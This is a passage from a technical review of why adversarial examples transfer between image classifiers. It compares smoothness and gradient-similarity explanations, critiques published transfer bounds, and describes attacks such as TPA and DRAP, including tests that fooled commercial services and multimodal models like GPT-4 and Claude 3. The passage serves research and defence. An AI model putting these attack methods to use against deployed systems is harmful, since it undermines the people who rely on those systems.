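Springer and colleagues proposed that transfer depends on the features the source and target models share. They altered one image until the source's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to a different image, then measured how similarly the target's second-to-last layer responded to the two images. With Xception as the target, the average cosine similarity between its two responses was 0.46 for an ordinary source, 0.59 for a source robust to perturbations of size 0.1, and 0.40 for a source robust to perturbations of size 5. With ViT as the target, the averages were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09, in the same order.

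So shared responses rise and fall much as transfer does. Springer and colleagues suggested that very robust networks don't use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks depend on. But they didn't measure smoothness, and an attack on the second-to-last layer might work better on a smoother network, so either explanation could account for their results.

### When smoothness and gradient similarity pull apart

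*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures both. Its source models were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. The researchers trained three networks for each setting, attacked them with PGD at limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and tested the examples on four other architectures per dataset. They measured smoothness by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, averaged over clean images.

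As adversarial training increased, transfer again rose and then fell. The pattern also appeared on commercial image-recognition services. At a limit of 16/255, examples from an ordinary ImageNette source fooled Alibaba's service 52.2% of the time. Adversarial training at size 1 raised this to 82.6%, but training at size 5 raised it only to 60.0%. At 8/255 the three figures were 18.6%, 35.0% and 15.6%, so the most robust source did worse than the ordinary one.

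Smoothness did not follow this pattern. It improved quickly with a little adversarial training, then more slowly, but it kept improving. The paper derives the reason from a Taylor expansion. If the loss over inputs is at a minimum at a training image, the gradient there is zero, and the most the loss can rise within an L2 distance ε is about

½σε²

where σ is the top eigenvalue. Adversarial training minimises the loss after this rise, so it penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of ε.

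Gradient similarity between source and target fell steadily over the same range. At first, the large gain in smoothness outweighed the small loss of similarity. Later, little smoothness was left to gain, while similarity kept falling.

The researchers suggested that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training in effect changes the training data, so the source learns from different images than the target does. They tested this with four other methods that alter the data: blending pairs of images, pasting patches from one image into another, blanking out regions, and label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. All four reduced gradient similarity on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, three of them did, but blanking out regions made little difference.

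Label smoothing is the most informative case because it made the source smoother on both datasets, but transfer got much worse. The table shows success rates on DenseNet-121, which was a target in both sets of experiments. The gradient penalties add the size of a gradient to the training loss. One uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, another the gradient of the raw scores with respect to the inputs, and a third the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

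| Training of the source | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7% | 93.0% | 42.7% |
| Label smoothing, mild | 43.4% | 61.8% | 14.7% |
| Pasted patches, strong | 15.1% | 22.6% | 9.3% |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 63.7% | 96.9% | 85.6% |
| Penalty on the scores' input gradient | 84.1% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Penalty on the loss's weight gradient | 62.8% | 92.8% | 51.1% |
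| SAM | 88.5% | 99.6% | 72.8% |
| SAM and the penalty on the scores | 91.5% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

The two input-gradient penalties gave the smoothest networks, but examples from those networks did not always transfer best, so smoothness over inputs does not determine transfer by itself. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the penalty on the loss's input gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons and the penalty on the scores' input gradient in 18 of 24. On ImageNette, SAM lost to the loss penalty in 21 of 24 comparisons and to the score penalty in all 24.

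SAM reduces the sharpness of the loss over weights. It also smoothed the loss over inputs, but less than the input penalties did, and the paper calls this effect marginal and unstable. Gradient similarity more likely explains SAM's success on CIFAR-10. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 source and a VGG-16 target was 0.141 after ordinary training and 0.139 with the penalty on the loss's input gradient. SAM raised it to 0.196, and adding the penalty on the scores raised it to 0.219. The researchers speculated that a SAM network behaves like an average of many networks, but nobody has established why its gradients align so well with those of other networks.

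Across all the source models, gradient similarity had a correlation with transfer of 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the perturbation limit, and smoothness had one of 0.41 to 0.77. Together they explained 69% to 92% of the variance in transfer. The source's accuracy and the attack's success on the source were more weakly correlated with transfer, never above 0.3, so heavy adversarial training is unlikely to hurt transfer simply by making the source inaccurate or hard to fool.

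The balance between smoothness and similarity depended on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-121 as the target, the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42 at a limit of 4/255 to 0.70 at 16/255, while the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59. This fits the geometry, because the cosine compares slopes at the clean image, and those slopes remain a good guide over a longer distance only if the surfaces don't bend much. The same reasoning explains why the penalty on the loss's input gradient hurt transfer at 4/255 and helped at 8/255.

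The rise and fall with adversarial training therefore rules out smoothness as a complete explanation. A very smooth source can transfer badly because its gradient points the wrong way, even without a sharp maximum. Smoothness still matters, since adding it to similarity improves the prediction of transfer, but how it helps is less clear. The paper argues that a smoother surface should have fewer and wider local maxima, though it didn't count them. A smoother surface would also make a gradient measured at one point a better guide to the surrounding region, which would help an attack even with no maxima to avoid. Ma and colleagues' alignment method doesn't settle the question either, because it too changed smoothness and similarity together.

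Fine-tuning a SAM-trained CIFAR-10 network at a high, constant learning rate and attacking the saved copies, as in *LGV*, reduced the attack's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 87.4% to 84.2% at a perturbation size of 4/255. Fine-tuning the network with SAM instead raised the rate to 91.6%. A wide region of weights evidently helps only if the networks in it are good source models.

In the other experiment, a vision transformer trained with SAM was a better source than a standard one against all six convolutional targets, by 11 to 32 points, although it was less accurate. The two transformers also differed in their pretraining and in how much the training altered the images, so SAM may not account for the whole difference.

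### Changing the weights during the attack

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Chen, Feng and colleagues tried to connect flatness over weights with flatness over inputs. Their attack adjusts the source's weights while it computes the adversarial example, and needs no extra training data. Each step has two parts:

1. The attack takes the source's loss on the current adversarial image plus its loss on the original, both with the correct label. It lowers this sum with one update of the weights in the style of SAM.
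2. It then averages gradients from random neighbours of the image on the altered network, much as Ge and colleagues' attack does, and moves the image uphill.

The weight update makes the source model more resistant to the example being built, so the method is in effect brief adversarial training on a single image. The attack restores the original weights when it finishes.

With ResNet-50 as the source, the attack fooled ViT-B/16 in 59.0% of cases, compared with 49.2% for Ge and colleagues' attack. Across nine transformer targets, it beat the best earlier attack by 6 to 10 percentage points with ResNet-50 as the source and by 3 to 6 points with ResNet-101.

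The theory behind it is less convincing. Chen and colleagues state that for any small change to the weights, some change to the input produces nearly the same output as the weight change does. This is trivially true as the weight change shrinks towards zero, because even an unaltered input gives nearly the same output, but it can fail for a weight change of fixed size. In the earlier network with two hidden units that cancel out, no change to the input can reproduce the effect of a 1% change in one weight.

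They also measured the gradients with respect to the inputs and the weights for a set of images, and found a correlation of 0.93 between their sizes. Much of this correlation could come from the network's confidence, because both gradients shrink as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label, even if sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights are otherwise unrelated.

A simpler explanation for the attack's success could be that the weights change at every step, so the gradients come from a series of slightly different networks, as they do in *LGV*. In that paper, adding random noise to the weights was enough to improve transfer, without any attempt to find a flatter region.

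## Do the mathematical bounds tie transfer to flatness?

The main published bounds tie transfer to flatness only in part. They have a term for smoothness or flatness, but they also rely on some similarity between the source and target models, and flatness can't make up for a lack of it. With realistic numbers, most of the bounds guarantee nothing.

### A lower bound from smoothness and gradient similarity

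Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the transfer rate under an L2 limit of ε. They call a model β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, everywhere. They also use s, the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. If both models classify every clean image correctly and the attack always fools the source, the untargeted bound simplifies to

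transfer rate ≥ [c_S − c_T − ε√(2 − 2s)] / (ε − c_T)

The numerator compares distances. Because the attack fooled the source, the perturbation must have moved the input at least c_S along the source's gradient. The two models' gradients point in different directions, so up to ε√(2 − 2s) of that movement may not carry over to the target. The remaining movement must exceed c_T, the distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target. The full version also subtracts the clean error rates of both models and a penalty for attacks that fail on the source.

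The smoothness enters through c_S and c_T. For the target,

c_T = max [W(x′) − L(x) + βε²/2] / ‖∇L(x)‖

where L(x) is the target's loss on the clean image, W(x′) is its lowest loss for any wrong label on the adversarial example, and the maximum is over all images. The term βε²/2 allows for curvature, since the loss may rise less than the slope at x suggests. The formula for c_S uses the source's losses, subtracts the curvature allowance and takes the minimum.

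A larger β lowers c_S and raises c_T, so the guarantee is weaker for models with rougher loss surfaces. This fits the local-maximum explanation. If the source's loss can bend sharply, an attack may fool the source without moving far along its gradient, so fooling the source is weaker evidence that the attack will fool other models.

### What the bound guarantees at realistic similarities

In the most favourable case with c_T = 0, the whole perturbation lies along the source's gradient, so c_S = ε. The bound is then 1 − √(2 − 2s):

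| Lowest cosine, s | Guaranteed transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −41% |
| 0.04 | −39% |
| 0.22 | −25% |
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 86% |

The bound guarantees some transfer only if the lowest cosine exceeds 0.5. The lowest cosine can't be higher than the average, which was 0.01 to 0.04 for the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues compared. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, the best-aligned source had an average cosine of about 0.22 with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The bound would be at most −25% for that pair, yet 96.6% of the examples transferred at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

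The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst-case perturbation. A perturbation along the source's gradient moves ε cos θ along the target's, which is half its length when the cosine is 0.5. The proof subtracts the most movement that any perturbation of length ε could lose between the source's gradient and the target's, which leaves nothing when the cosine is 0.5.

Measurements by Ma and colleagues on ResNet-50 suggest that c_T is not small. Yang and colleagues argue that it is, on the grounds that β is small and gradients are relatively large. But the clean images Ma and colleagues measured had an average top eigenvalue of 4.16 and an average gradient norm of 0.056. For ε = 1, the curvature term alone would add 4.16/(2 × 0.056), or about 37, to c_T. The clean loss offsets little of this for a confidently classified image. The bound no longer applies once c_T reaches ε, the maximum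 perturbation size, which is only 1 here.

A standard ReLU network doesn't satisfy the smoothness condition, because its gradient can jump where two linear pieces meet, and no finite β bounds the rate of change there.

The quantity c_T is also somewhat circular, because it contains W(x′), the target's loss on the adversarial example. Computing c_T requires running the target on that example, which already shows whether the example transferred.

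### Measuring curvature only on clean images

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* keeps the same formula but replaces the global β with σ, the largest top eigenvalue of the Hessian on the data. σ can be estimated from a sample of images and is never larger than β, so the result looks like a tighter bound. The paper motivates its experiments on smoothness by arguing that a smoother source has a higher c_S and therefore a better guarantee.

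However, the proof depends on the curvature at some point between the clean image and the adversarial example, while σ measures curvature on data from the normal data distribution. The paper suggests that many adversarial examples lie outside that distribution, so σ could miss high curvature between the two points.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the clean input is at u = 0 and the source has a spike at u = 1. At the clean input, the loss is 0.03, the slope 0.05 and the curvature about 0.07. If the curvature stayed that low, the loss at u = 1 could be at most about 0.12. It is actually 2.13, because the curvature has a magnitude of 50 at the top of the spike. The modified theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the loss curves no more between the two points than it does on clean data, which rules out the sharp private maxima in dispute.

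### The upper bound

Yang and colleagues also proved that transfer must be rare under some conditions:

transfer rate ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [m − εB(1 + √((1 + s̄)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ_S and ξ_T are the models' average losses on clean images, m is the smallest loss that either model gives any wrong label on a clean image, B is the largest gradient norm, and s̄ is the highest cosine between the gradients. The denominator must be positive.

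They concluded that smooth models with perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer. That is formally correct, but the angle between the gradients has little effect on the bound. When the cosine of that angle falls from 1 to 0, the factor multiplying εB falls only from 2 to 1.71. Suppose both average losses are 0.1, m = 3, εB = 0.5 and βε² = 0.2. The bound is then 11.1% for models with identical gradients and 10.3% for models with perpendicular ones. The 11.1% bound also applies when the target is the source model itself, so in this example transfer is rare mainly because the attack rarely succeeds even on the source.

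Their reason for requiring smoothness is still a good one. Two jagged decision boundaries can stay close together even when the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, and a perturbation that crosses one boundary will then usually cross the other. So roughness doesn't always prevent transfer, and it can make similar models look different when one compares their gradients at single points.

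They tested this by training ensembles, groups of networks that classify together, to have dissimilar gradients. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm at each training image raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the steepest point found near each image raised it to 50.5%. So dissimilar gradients alone were not enough. But the attack targeted the ensemble directly, and a gradient penalty makes each network harder to fool even if it has no effect on transfer.

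### A guarantee that doesn't mention flatness

Another theorem, in the appendix of *TRS*, uses neither gradients nor smoothness. Suppose two binary classifiers each misclassify at most a fraction η of natural images. Suppose also that the attack changes the distribution of images by at most ρ in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the attack fails on the source classifier with probability a, it fails on the target with probability at most a + 2η + ρ.

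The theorem rests on the idea that accurate classifiers agree on natural-looking inputs. Its guarantee is empty for adversarial examples that keep their true labels. The source model is wrong with probability at most η on natural images and at least 1 − a on adversarial ones, so the change in distribution, ρ, must be at least 1 − a − η. Putting that minimum into the formula gives a failure probability of at most 1 + η, which is true of any probability. The theorem can only be useful if the attack changes the true labels of some images, for instance by turning a 3 into a real 7.

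### Fan and colleagues' bound on the loss gap

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, questioned the common belief that flat examples transfer better. They studied the gap D(x) = T(x) − S(x), where T is the target's loss and S the source's. Their main theorem, for an adversarial example x′ = x + r with a small perturbation r, is

E[D(x′)²] ≤ E[D(x)² + C‖r‖²‖∇D(x)‖²]
 + (1 + C) E[‖r‖²‖∇S(x′)‖²]
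 + 2 E[‖r‖² Σ|∂²S(x′)/∂xᵢ²|]

E is an average over images, C is a constant no larger than 1, and the sum in the last line runs over all pixel values. The first line measures how much the models' losses and gradients differ on clean images. The second line measures the steepness of the source model's loss at the adversarial example, and the third measures its curvature there.

Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to refer only to the gradient term. An example can have a small gradient and a large second derivative, so they conclude that flatness "does not necessarily guarantee" better transfer.

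Minimising the slope alone doesn't necessarily minimise the sum of the magnitudes of the slope and the second derivative. The paper illustrates this with f(x) = sin(x²). At the first peak to the right of zero, x ≈ 1.25, the slope is 0 but the second derivative has a magnitude of about 6.3. At x ≈ 0.81, the second derivative is 0 and the slope is about 1.3, so the sum falls from about 6.3 to about 1.3.

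The calculation is right, but it has little to do with transfer because it involves only one function and no target model. The point at x ≈ 0.81 is partway up the slope, where f is only 0.61, rather than at a peak. Many researchers would call the peak at x ≈ 1.25 sharp, since curvature is one of the usual measures of flatness. By that measure, the illustration shows only that a zero slope at one point doesn't make the surrounding region flat.

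### Does the extra term show that flat examples fail?

A large upper bound doesn't imply a large gap. If the target is an exact copy of the source, D is zero everywhere and every adversarial example transfers, however sharp its peak. The gradient and curvature terms in the bound can still be large. So the theorem can't show that sharp examples fail, or that an example with a small gradient fails because of its curvature.

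The second-derivative term isn't even needed. Let a and b be the two models' gradients at the adversarial example. The proof starts from

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b

and assumes that a · b is not negative, on the grounds that adversarial examples usually have some effect on the target. With that assumption one can simply drop the last term, because it only makes the difference smaller. Fan and colleagues instead replace it with an expression in second derivatives. By their own sign condition that expression is also zero or negative, but they take its absolute value and add it to the bound. This turns something that reduces the gap into an apparent penalty.

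The sign condition requires the source's loss to be straight or to curve upwards along every pixel direction at the adversarial example. As explained earlier, this is true within each linear piece of a ReLU network, but the loss can peak only where pieces meet. The second-derivative term leaves out the bends at those boundaries, so it doesn't capture the peaks that the local-maximum explanation relies on.

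Their conclusion is still true. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the source had only a broad hill, so the attack stopped on a flat maximum. The adversarial example then failed to transfer because the target had no hill there, which is a difference between the models rather than the effect of a hidden second derivative.

### Where an unshared maximum would have to appear

In the final bound, the target appears only in the model-difference term, so a maximum that the target lacks would have to show up there. Fan and colleagues argue that this term is usually small because both models should do well on clean images, and models with similar losses should have similar gradients.

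The second part of that argument is weak because the networks Liu and colleagues compared had almost perpendicular gradients. If two perpendicular gradients have the same length g, then ‖∇D‖² is 2g². This term may still be small in absolute size, because gradients on clean images are small. With Ma and colleagues' averages for ResNet-50, 2g² is about 0.006, while the squared gradient length at attacked images is about 0.2.

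But the term is small because it compares the models at the clean image, where they are most likely to agree. Suppose the source's loss is 0 around the clean image, then climbs to 3 and levels off, while the target's loss stays at 0 throughout. An attack that reaches the plateau produces a flat example that doesn't fool the target. The models have the same loss and gradient at the clean image, and the source's gradient and second derivatives are zero on the plateau, so every term of the bound is zero. But the squared gap between the two losses at the adversarial example is 9.

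The theorem rules out such a case only by requiring small perturbations. According to the appendix, larger perturbations are acceptable because an attack takes many small steps. But in this example the gap builds up on the slope between the clean image and the plateau, and the bound has no term for that slope.

The proof also has a problem where it replaces the target's gradient at the adversarial example with quantities measured on the source and on clean images. It assumes that adversarial examples are less probable in nature than clean images, then uses an inequality that implies they are at least as probable, which is a contradiction except in special cases. The last step, from the loss gap to the target's loss, also fails. If the source's loss is 2 and the target's is 1, the squared gap is 1. The published inequality would then require the target's squared loss to be at least 2² − 1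 = 3, but it is 1. A correct version is that the target's loss is at least the source's loss minus the square root of the largest squared gap.

Fan and colleagues also assume that the target's loss on an adversarial example is never higher than the source's, and say that discussing transfer attacks only makes sense under this condition. The assumption is plausible for a strong iterated attack, which nearly always fools its source, but doubtful for a single-step attack. In the benchmark in the first section, the one-step attack fooled its source, ResNet-50, 49.2% of the time and a target, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. Those are error rates rather than losses, and VGG-16 probably mislabelled some of the clean images, but they suggest that the target's loss is sometimes higher. The assumption matters only for the second-derivative term, so it could be dropped along with that term.

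### The attack based on Fan and colleagues' bound

Their attack, TPA, maximises the source's loss at x′ minus λ times the average gradient norm at random neighbours of x′. They set λ to 5, used ten neighbours per step, and let each pixel change by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They avoid computing the Hessian by using the difference between the gradient at each neighbour and the gradient a short distance uphill.

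They say that earlier gradient penalties act only at x′, whereas theirs also controls curvature by covering the neighbourhood. This overstates the difference, since Ge and colleagues' attack also penalises the gradient at random points near x′. They leave that attack out of the comparison, although it is the most similar to theirs.

The table shows success rates from ResNet-50 at a limit of 16/255. All the attacks ran for 20 steps.

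| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.9% | 68.6% | 43.1% | 55.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 95.0% | 93.8% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Shuffling and rotating image blocks | 97.0% | 93.6% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TPA | 99.7% | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.0% |

These are large gains on the two transformers. The researchers picked the 10,000 ImageNet photographs at random and counted every misclassified image, so the rates probably include images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack. TPA also computes 21 gradients per step, compared with one for momentum. Targeted examples remained much harder to transfer. TPA succeeded 31.9% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 13.4% on ViT, compared with 22.0% and 9.7% for the best rival.

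Fan and colleagues also tested 100 examples on commercial systems and asked a volunteer to rate how well each answer matched the picture. The volunteer gave one of the two lowest scores to 79 of Google's classifications, 56 of GPT-4's descriptions and 62 of Claude 3's. Fan and colleagues report no scores for the unaltered pictures, so it is uncertain how many of these failures the attack caused.

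TPA's results support seeking flatness better than the bound does. In Ge and colleagues' attack, most of the gain came from averaging gradients over neighbours. In TPA's published formula, the neighbours' gradients enter only as differences, so plain averaging is a less likely explanation for its gain. TPA's success rate also rose as λ increased, then fell when λ became too large. The TPA paper attributes the fall to the attack seeking flat regions where the examples no longer fool the source model. This fits the earlier point that flatness helps only where the loss is high.

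### Source and target models as two distributions

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends Qin and colleagues' work with a statistical bound. The paper treats the source models as a random sample from one distribution of models and the target as a draw from another, which formalizes the earlier analogy with training.

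They measure risk, which is high when the attack fails. Let R_T be the average risk over possible targets and R̂_S the average over the source models the attacker has. With high probability,

R_T(x′) ≤ R̂_S(x′) + [max R̂_S(x′ + v) − R̂_S(x′)] + Δ/c₁ + c₂q + κ

- R̂_S(x′) is how badly the attack does on the source models themselves.
- The bracket is sharpness, the most that the risk can rise when one shifts the example by v within a radius ρ.
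- Δ is the discrepancy between the source and target distributions.
- q is an upper limit on the example's risk over the whole source distribution, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that trade off against each other.
- κ allows for having only a finite sample of source models.

The bound combines two steps. The first goes from the sampled source models to the whole source distribution and uses sharpness and κ. The second goes from the source distribution to the target distribution and uses only Δ and c₂q. The proof therefore uses flatness only to generalize from the sampled models to others like them, not to a different kind of target.

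Even the first step guarantees little in practice. For an image with d pixel values, K source models and a perturbation limit of γ, the main part of κ is

κ ≈ √( d log(1 + γ²/ρ²) / (4(K − 1)) )

With one source model, which is all that most of the attacks discussed so far use, the denominator is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. With ten models, 150,528 pixel values and ρ = γ, κ is about 54. If the risk runs from 0 to 1, the bound is useful only when it is below 1, which would require more than 26,000 source models. A larger ρ reduces κ but also widens the region that has to be flat.

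### When the target's architecture is missing

The discrepancy Δ is simplest in its total-variation form, where risk lies between 0 and 1, c₁ = 1, and the c₂q term disappears. Δ is then the largest difference in average risk between source and target models over all allowed examples that work well on the sources. Because Δ compares how models respond to attacks rather than how they were built, a transformer could have a low discrepancy from a set of convolutional networks if the same examples fooled both.

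However, the bound doesn't guarantee this. The ten-step attack in the first section's benchmark fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and ViT 7.5%. If these were the only source and target models, the difference in risk on these examples would average about 0.92. Δ has to be at least that large, so the bound would hold even if transfer failed almost completely.

Making an adversarial example flatter wouldn't reduce Δ, which is the worst case over every example that fools the source models, flat or sharp. A single region inside the ball whose examples fool all the source models and none of the targets would push Δ close to 1. The bound would then give no guarantee for any other example of the same image, including those that transfer well.

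Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sharpness alone is insufficient and that they can't compute the terms that depend on the target. Their full theorem can therefore help in designing attacks, but an attacker couldn't check its guarantee. Based on the theorem, they choose source models that respond differently to attacks, hoping that the target resembles at least some of them.

DRAP, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, uses four kinds of source model: convolutional networks and transformer-like networks, each with ordinary and adversarial training. For each kind, it collects several sets of weights along a training run, much as *LGV* does. It then searches each model separately for the nearby shift that most weakens the attack, because a shift that weakens it on one model may not weaken it on another. Zheng and colleagues report that DRAP beat 23 earlier attacks on ImageNet-style images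 and CIFAR-10. Including more architectures among the source models is sensible, but it doesn't show that flatness alone can make an attack transfer to an architecture that isn't included.

### How much flatness can contribute

No bound that uses only the source model can guarantee transfer, because for any adversarial example, however flat the source model's loss is around it, one can define a target model that classifies it correctly. A useful bound must therefore assume or measure something about the pair of models. Yang and colleagues use the cosine between the two models' gradients. Fan and colleagues use the difference between the models on clean images, and assume that their gradients at the adversarial example don't oppose each other. Zheng and colleagues use the discrepancy between distributions.

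The earlier comparison between the target's loss T and a shifted copy of the source's loss S leads to a simpler inequality, which separates what flatness contributes from what the models must share. For a small shift v:

T(x′) ≥ S(x′) − F − e

F is the largest drop in the source's loss within a distance ‖v‖ of the example, and e is the amount by which T(x′) is below S(x′ + v). A flat example has a small F, which allows a larger e.

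In the one-dimensional example, a model makes an error when its loss exceeds 1.5, and the shift is at most 0.2. On the spike, S is 2.13 and F is 0.80, so the guaranteed loss is at most 1.33, too low to guarantee transfer even if e is zero. On the broad hill, S is 3 and F is 0.015, so the example is certain to transfer if e is below about 1.48. Flatness therefore allows for a moderate mismatch between the models, but if the target has no hill there, e is close to 3 and the bound no longer guarantees transfer.

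An attacker can measure S and F on the source model, but e depends on the target. The nearest substitute for measuring e is to test the example on other models trained for the same task, as Levy and colleagues did to rank their examples.

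## What else could explain a failure to transfer?

The best-supported rival explanation is that the two networks rely on different patterns in the data, which can stop an adversarial example from transferring whatever the shape of the source network's loss surface. Other researchers attribute the failure to perturbations that leave the image too close to natural images of its true label, or to perturbations whose pixel changes work only in combination. Some of these ideas compete with the local-maximum explanation, while others largely restate it.

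### Patterns that both networks learned

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that many perturbations work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. For example, a texture too faint for people to notice might be more common in photographs of frogs than of dogs, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using it.

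They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, where E is an average over natural images. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation r of each image:

E[ min y · f(x + r) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with that label by making a small change to the input. On this account, an adversarial example transfers if the target model learned the features that the attack changed.

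To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. The researchers then trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
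|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% in the last row must come from the perturbations. Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero.

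Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on ordinary photographs were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, and one that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways might both score higher and be fooled more often. But the source network is the same throughout, so its sharpness can't explain the differences between architectures.

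Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models, each trained on a separate part of the input. The features account, unlike the local-maximum account, also predicts that examples computed on one would not fool the other, but that examples computed on a model trained on the whole input should fool both. Springer and colleagues found something similar in real networks, where their slightly robust networks shared features with every ordinary network they tested, although no ordinary network shared many features with all the others.

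### Nakkiran's examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful. The attack minimises the sum of two losses:

L(x′, t) on the source + the average of L(x′, y) on ten other networks

Nakkiran's attack minimises a loss with two terms. The first pushes the source network towards a wrong label t, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label y. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and the perturbation was limited to 8/255. Nakkiran tested the examples on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack, then repeated the relabelling experiment, replacing every label with the next one in the list.

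| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training, correct on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training, gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network learned almost nothing from the perturbations. It learned the visible shapes with their shifted labels, which is why the 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing.

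Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend in their earlier plot, where images from which a new network learns little also transfer poorly. Both sides therefore accept that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns and others exploit quirks of one network.

Those quirks sound like pockets, but Nakkiran didn't measure the loss surface around them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They made examples by Nakkiran's method, with a limit of 16/255, then applied the same random flips, crops, colour changes and rotations of up to 2 degrees used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the chosen wrong label 95.1% of the time, but Nakkiran-style examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of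 them went back to the correct label.

A small pocket would produce this result, but so would other shapes. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the source gives the adversarial image (0.3, 0.8) a score of −0.2, and therefore the wrong label. Mirroring the image swaps the pixels to (0.8, 0.3), which gets a score of 1.3 and the correct label, even though the region of wrong predictions fills half the plane. Flips and crops move an image a long way in pixel space, so a better test for pockets would add small amounts of noise and record where the label changes.

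Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile without any fragile pattern in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data. But once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. Fitting individual errors could plausibly give a network irregularities that other networks don't share, though Nakkiran reports no transfer test for this network.

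### Sorting examples by how other networks react

Crawford and colleagues call examples that don't rely on features "adversarial bugs". To find them, they trained four more copies of the source from different starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. Each adversarial example gets a score:

score = D(clean image, adversarial image) / typical D between clean images with those two labels

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' average output probabilities, and is zero when the two sets are identical. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs change as if the image had changed its label, and a score near 0 means they barely change. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 examples that scored below 0.1. Each column is a ResNet-50 trained with a different method. One of the methods is SAM, which flattens the loss over weights.

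| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For ordinary networks, bugs are common at tiny perturbations and almost disappear by 8/255. Many transfer experiments limit perturbations to 8/255 or 16/255. If the same holds on ImageNet, quirks of individual training runs explain few failures at those sizes, and something else must cause the failures between different architectures.

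The score measures transfer, so it can't show that using features causes transfer. The relabelling experiment is better evidence. With random wrong labels, networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs, and networks trained on Nakkiran-style examples reached 11.3%. Some low-scoring examples at 1/255 may have stopped just past the source's decision boundary, though the other networks should then have lost some confidence.

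Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around one high-scoring and one low-scoring example from the same ResNet-50. They used the loss for the chosen wrong label, so a successful attack ends in a dip, and the dip around the low-scoring example was much sharper. This is the most important comparison for the local-maximum explanation, but it covers only one example of each kind. They plotted the loss along two random directions, which makes the result slightly more convincing, because a dip that is sharp along both is probably sharp along many others.

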